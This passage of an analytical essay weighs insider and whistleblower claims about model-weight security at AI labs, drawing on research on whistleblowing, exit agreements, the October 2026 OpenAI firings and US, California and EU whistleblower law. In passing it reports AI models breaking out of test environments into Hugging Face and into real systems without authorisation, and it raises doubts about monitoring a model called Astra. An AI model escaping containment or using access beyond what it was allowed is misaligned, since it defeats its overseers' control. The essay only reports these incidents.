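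Publicity alone can lead to a lawsuit or a fall in the share price. A restatement is stronger evidence, because the company is admitting that its earlier figures were wrong. This suggests that many of the allegations had substance, though it doesn't show what proportion were true.

Security has no equivalent of an accounting restatement. A lab that finds a flaw usually fixes it and tells nobody, and the repair may destroy the evidence. Accounting allegations also concern something that happened, while Zatko, Baig and Saunders were describing what people could have done. The fraud studies therefore apply only loosely to security claims. They are a reason not to dismiss insiders, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a claim like Saunders's is to be true.

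Data on internal reports come closest to giving a success rate for insider claims. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees at over 900 American companies made through hotlines and similar channels. A one-standard-deviation increase in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years. This is probably because managers who hear about problems early can fix them, though companies that encourage reports may simply be better run.

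NAVEX, which supplied those records, publishes yearly benchmarks. In recent ones, company investigators substantiated between 40% and 50% of the reports they closed, and they substantiated named reports more often than anonymous ones. Most of these reports concern matters like harassment and misuse of expenses, the investigators work for the company, and an unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false. Even so, a rate near half is a good reason not to assume that every sincere employee is correct.

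Welch and Stubben found that managers were roughly 50% more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. People may pass on a colleague's story only when it seems solid, or secondhand reports may concern different kinds of misconduct. Either way, Saunders's claim isn't much less credible just because he may have heard about some of the flaws from others.

### Whether motive predicts a false claim

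Companies usually respond to an accuser by pointing to a motive. Saunders had resigned, but Twitter had fired Zatko, Meta had fired Baig and OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner, and each company gave a reason that reflected badly on the man it fired. However, a company can also fire someone because of his warning, so when he first gave the warning matters more than whether he has a grievance. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Zatko's statement that he went to government agencies only after his internal reports had gone unheeded. Baig had also complained to superiors before he was fired, and Aschenbrenner wrote his memo months before OpenAI dismissed him. A claim an employee made before the dispute can't be revenge for it, though he may describe the problem more harshly afterwards.

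Researchers have studied money more thoroughly than grievance as a motive for whistleblowing, especially in health care. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money recovered, and health care companies bill the government heavily. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. They found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

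Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, tested this more directly using court rulings that changed how much a whistleblower could expect to gain. When the expected reward rose, people filed more suits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted liars, that share should have fallen.

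These results apply to programmes in which an official checks the claim before anyone is paid. Neither Saunders nor Aschenbrenner stood to receive such a reward. Twitter had already paid Zatko a settlement of roughly $7 million over his departure, and he might have qualified for an SEC award if his complaint had led to a large penalty. Nothing suggests that the settlement or the possible award made his account less accurate.

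A policy goal is harder to assess as a motive, and there seems to be no comparable study of it. Saunders wanted whistleblower protection and regulation, and the Harrises wanted the government to become more involved in AI. Someone with such a goal probably won't invent a flaw, but may choose the most alarming accurate wording or round a number up. In these accounts, "hundreds" and "any employee" are the phrases most likely to have been chosen this way. Sharp's motive was different from all of these. He was hiding a crime, and the reporters he spoke to didn't know there was anything to ask about.

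### Four features to look for

Zatko's claim about access at Twitter held up well because he had been responsible for the company's security and could specify which people he was counting. His claim that Twitter deceived the FTC, which concerned meetings he had not described attending, has held up less well. So an insider's direct responsibility makes their claims more reliable, but only on matters within their job.

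Documents establish what someone knew and when. Records of Baig's red-team exercise would be stronger evidence than his recollection of it. A company or an investigator can also use dates to look for the right logs.

Independent confirmation is the most valuable of the four, and the only one that would have exposed Sharp quickly. It is also the one readers most often wrongly think they have, because two reports may share a source.

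In July 2026, federal judge Rita Lin applied a similar standard to anonymous claims about WhatsApp. She dismissed a suit that relied on unnamed whistleblowers to allege that Meta could read encrypted messages, because the plaintiffs had not explained how the whistleblowers knew. If the knowledge was secondhand, she wanted a reason to think it was reliable, according to Courthouse News. She also refused to punish the plaintiffs, because Meta's evidence did not conclusively rule the allegations out. She gave them until August to refile, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*. Most of the anonymous accounts of AI labs would fail her test as published, though the reporters may privately know more.

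| Account | Responsible for security | Documents | Dates | Independent confirmation | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | No | None public | Only "long periods", up to February 2024 | Of lax controls, not of access to weights | Flaws probable; "hundreds" plausible |
| Aschenbrenner's memo | No | The memo, unpublished | 2023 | Other staff complaints; ratings in 2026 | General weakness probable |
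| Gladstone's researcher | Apparently not | Internal records that he described | None | None, and he may be Saunders | Plausible, and worth checking |
| Reuters' five sources | Unknown | None cited | From before November 2022 | Hacktron's break-in | Wide access to code very likely |
| The New York Times' two employees | Unknown | E-mails that reporters saw | Months before July 2026 | The models' break-out in July | Warning established; it concerned containment |

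Nobody in the table has all four features. The two employees with the e-mails come closest, but they were not talking about theft. Gladstone's researcher described the most useful document, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen it.

Saunders's account is less well supported than Zatko's, mainly because he never said how he arrived at his number of people with access. As the executive in charge of security, Zatko could ask Twitter's engineers who had access, while Saunders could be sure only of his own. This difference matters less for whether the flaws existed, since an engineer who discovers that he can reach a file he shouldn't is a good witness to that flaw, whatever his job title.

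The comparison with Zatko also makes Saunders's claim more plausible. Half of Twitter's staff had production access because the company gave it to every new engineer and did not change that practice for over a decade. A company can end up with access this broad without conspiracy or unusual incompetence if it grows quickly and puts off restricting access. OpenAI grew even faster than Twitter, so Saunders's figure of "hundreds" is less surprising than it first sounds.

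## Which employees speak and which stay silent

Only six former lab employees have commented under their own names on how well frontier labs protect their weights or algorithmic secrets. Five of them worked at OpenAI.

| Speaker | Lab | Job | Left | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic | Security, part-time | 2022 | How labs in general rate on RAND's scale |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Alignment researcher | February 2024 | Who could have stolen GPT-4 |
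| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Alignment researcher | April 2024, fired | Weights and algorithmic secrets |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Security as a neglected priority |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Head of policy research | October 2024 | Theft as a policy problem for every lab |
| Will DePue | OpenAI | Researcher | April 2026 | Speed ahead of security |

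Toner is missing because she sat on OpenAI's board and was never an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also missing. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that people were surely trying to steal AI companies' most valuable methods and might be succeeding.

Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike, half of the six people in the table, did safety research at OpenAI, all on the team that Leike led. The other three did different work, and only Ladish worked in security. Nobody in the table comes from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

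Some of the concentration at OpenAI could be luck. If a quarter of the people who might have spoken worked there, and all six speakers had acted independently, the chance of five or more coming from OpenAI would be about 0.5%. But three of the six were close colleagues who probably influenced one another. Counting them as one speaker leaves four, three of them from OpenAI, and the chance of three or more is about 5%. The concentration is probably real, but six people are not much evidence for it.

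Some Anthropic employees do speak publicly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. He was due to testify before the New York City Council in October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

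Coxon had spent three years working on pre-training, the long first stage that produces a model's weights, at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Few people were better placed to compare how the two labs protect their weights. He does not seem to have complained about the risk of theft. He may have thought both labs' protections were adequate, but someone who fears that AI will escape human control also has little reason to raise weight security with a huge audience.

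### The missing security engineers

Security engineers can see the permission lists and logs that would confirm or refute a claim like Saunders's, but almost none have spoken publicly. They have unusually good reasons to stay silent, because they can often fix a flaw themselves, and complaining about it in public means criticising their own team. Future employers would also hesitate to hire a security engineer who had discussed the last employer's weaknesses with a reporter. Most of those who have spoken noticed the problems while doing other jobs, and several were already worried about where AI was heading.

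Public silence also doesn't mean that nobody complained. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders, collected cases from AI and other technology companies. In most of them, the person raised the concern internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. A lab that fixed its flaws promptly would therefore produce few public accounts. AIWI's cases probably understate how often companies resolve concerns internally, because a problem that a manager quietly solves rarely becomes a case study.

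AIWI's 2025 appeal *Call on AI Companies* reported that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' internal reporting channels. Five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI, the exception, published its policy after public pressure over its exit agreements. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees (*Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025).

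### Exit agreements, secrecy and live flaws

Until May 2024, OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and anyone who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Such a promise covers true criticism as well as false, so an employee who signed could not safely tell a reporter that security was poor, even without revealing any secrets.

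OpenAI withdrew the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. The company later told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement clauses for all current and former employees and notified them in May 2024, with a follow-up and revised documents in July. Senator Warren's office (2024) released a letter that recounts this and asks Altman for more information. The letter also describes a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

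Warren asked in her letter how many reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. The answers would help to show whether staff stayed silent because they were content, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them. A year later, AIWI found that no major AI company published data on outcomes.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

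Since OpenAI's exit agreements ended, Saunders is the only person who has described, under his own name, a way to steal a model. Many more accounts should have followed if the agreements had been the main thing keeping people quiet. Either few others knew of a way, or other restraints mattered more.

One such restraint is the duty of confidentiality, which remained after the non-disparagement clauses were withdrawn. A useful account of a security flaw would include where the weights were, which program could load them and how someone could get past the controls, and a lab could plausibly call all of that a trade secret. Federal trade secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover reports of weak security that breaks no law.

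A conscientious employee also has to consider that details of a flaw could help thieves. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and publish afterwards. This works for an outsider like Hacktron, which can test whether the flaw is still there. A former employee has lost the access needed to check, as Gladstone's source had, and may never know when it is safe to give details. So both careful witnesses and careless or exaggerating ones would give vague accounts like Saunders's.

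### The dismissals of October 2026

The restraints on current staff became more visible when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its models' break-out into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI gave only general reasons for the firings. On 1 October, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reports. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations, and did not link the firings to METR or to the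 Hugging Face incident.

The researchers' explanations are more specific and differ from person to person. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

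In their joint letter of 8 October, they also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They worried that the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, so it had not ended that work.

The three different reasons for the firings fit OpenAI's claim of several separate violations better than they fit a purge of everyone who dealt with METR. But OpenAI fired all three people at about the same time, and two had worked on the same embarrassing investigation, so the researchers' suspicion is reasonable. Both sides could be partly right, because safety researchers who share drafts with outsiders often work close to the limits of company rules, and a company that no longer trusts them will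 probably find a breach if it looks. No independent body appears to have examined the evidence.

If Wang's explanation is accurate, an employee kept permission to read an executive's mailbox in 2026 after it was no longer needed, because nobody acted on a request to remove it. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the case involved e-mail rather than model weights, but leftover permissions are a common way for access to become too broad.

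Whoever is right, colleagues who cannot tell which rule the three broke may avoid outside safety groups altogether. They have not seen the documents, so they cannot check the company's account against them.

### Why weak security may not count as wrongdoing

Federal law has no general protection for whistleblowers at private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private employees have to rely on separate laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. No federal law appears to require a lab to guard its model weights to any particular standard, so a lab could have terrible security without breaking federal law.

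Saunders raised this problem at the 2024 Senate hearing. He wanted protection for people who report a risk to society as well as those who report a suspected crime, and said it was very unclear which parts of the government would understand a given issue. Toner added that an insider should not have to guess whether a concern was financial enough for the SEC. Blumenthal agreed that a strict reading of whistleblower laws might not cover a failure to develop safety features, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024).

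A lab that sells shares to the public comes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law Baig used against Meta. An employee could then report that the lab had misled investors about its security, but Baig's difficulties show how hard it can be to turn a security complaint into one about shareholders.

#### California's laws

California, where most of the American labs have their headquarters, has a broader law. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects private-sector employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Until recently, it would have given little protection to employees who reported poor security for model weights, because poor security broke no obvious law.

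SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, changed that when it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover, among other things, how the company stops people inside or outside it from transferring unreleased model weights without permission. A lab that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and an employee who reports it should count as having reported a violation.

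SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer who guards model weights, but it may not include an interpretability researcher like Saunders. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Other employees can still use section 1102.5 to report a breach.

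SB 53 protects eligible employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first ground is more useful for reporting weak security around model weights. If the company had claimed in its published framework that its access controls worked, an employee who reported that engineers could bypass them would not have to predict what a thief might do with the model. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the catastrophic-risk threshold and write as if it were the only ground for protection.

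Because companies write their own frameworks, a lab can promise only "appropriate" access controls, which gives a whistleblower very little to measure it against.

#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law was broken. A less discussed part of the bill matters more for protecting model weights, because it expressly covers reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI, including by theft. Saunders's claim about GPT-4 would almost certainly be covered.

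In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress has to pass each year. Lawmakers were still working on that bill in early December, and neither version appears to have become law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

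The EU already has something similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the AI Act builds on the EU whistleblower directive. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer that seriously neglected the security of its model weights could be breaking the law there.

| Law | Whom it protects | Would a report of weak weight security qualify? |
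|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of companies that sell shares to the public | Only if the report concerned shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Probably, if the lab broke its published framework |
| SB 53 | California staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | Yes, for a breach of the framework; otherwise only for a catastrophic risk |
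| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | AI company staff | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | People who work in the EU | Probably, if security was inadequate under the AI Act |

None of the American measures would protect someone who went straight to a reporter or posted on X, as DePue did. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act.

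These laws mainly protect people from losing their jobs, but all six speakers in the tally spoke publicly after leaving theirs or on the way out. Better protection might do more to bring forward current staff, including security engineers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concludes that programmes work better when they also offer money, anonymity and advice. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a financial reward.

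### Why so many accounts come from OpenAI

OpenAI may simply have had worse security than other labs. Its models broke into another company, and Hacktron got into its code. But Huamani reports that, within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The two companies also received the same rating in December 2026. Nobody has published a break-in test of Anthropic or Google DeepMind comparable to Hacktron's, so OpenAI's poor result can't be compared with theirs.

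Company size explains little, because Google and Meta are far larger than OpenAI. Media attention probably explains more. OpenAI makes the best-known AI product, so reporters have more reason to look for its former employees and are more likely to write about a complaint against it.

OpenAI has also had more public disputes than its rivals. Its board removed and then reinstated Altman in 2023, much of the Superalignment team left the next year, and the company has fired at least five researchers whom it accused of leaking or mishandling information. Such disputes produce former employees who have a grievance and no job to protect. They also produce networks of former colleagues, such as Saunders, Kokotajlo and others who signed "A Right to Warn" together, and speaking up is easier when friends have already done it.

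Silence elsewhere could mean better security, and Aschenbrenner thought Google's was probably the best. At Anthropic it could also mean loyalty. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and an employee who believes Anthropic is the more careful company may not want to help its competitors by embarrassing it. At xAI, fear is at least as plausible an explanation, since the company sued a departing engineer, though over copied files, not criticism. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company, which AIWI did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign on whistleblowing.

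Anonymous accounts suggest that concerns about security were not limited to OpenAI. Gladstone heard from worried insiders at several labs in 2024, and two unnamed people gave the Financial Times a poor rating of Anthropic. OpenAI may well have been somewhat worse, but the larger number of complaints about it is probably due more to publicity and quarrels than to a large difference in security.

### How much silence proves

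Suppose that 20 people at a lab know of a flaw, and each has a 2% chance of ever speaking publicly about it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them speaks is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 67\%$$

Silence is then likely even if the flaw exists. Someone who initially put the chance of the flaw at 50% should lower it only to about 40% after hearing nothing. If each of the 20 people instead had a 20% chance of speaking about a real flaw, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, and silence would be strong evidence against the flaw.

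The chance that a lab employee will speak out is probably much closer to 2%. Reuters found five people who knew of OpenAI's weaknesses, and none gave their names.

People at the same lab share an employer, so their decisions about speaking are not independent. Suppose an employee has a 20% chance of speaking on average, but half of labs frighten everyone into silence and each person at the other labs has a 40% chance. The chance that nobody reveals a flaw known to 20 people at one lab is then about 50%, compared with about 1% if they decided independently. So everyone at a lab with serious problems could stay silent even if employees elsewhere speak fairly often.

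Whether anyone speaks depends as much on how many people know as on how willing they are to talk. If 300 people had known how to steal GPT-4, and each had a 2% chance of speaking publicly, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been about 0.2%. Saunders did speak, but no colleague has publicly described the same flaws since. It is therefore unlikely that hundreds of people knew about them, unless the chance of speaking was much lower than 2%. Saunders claimed only that hundreds could have used the flaws, and his colleagues' silence is much weaker evidence against that.
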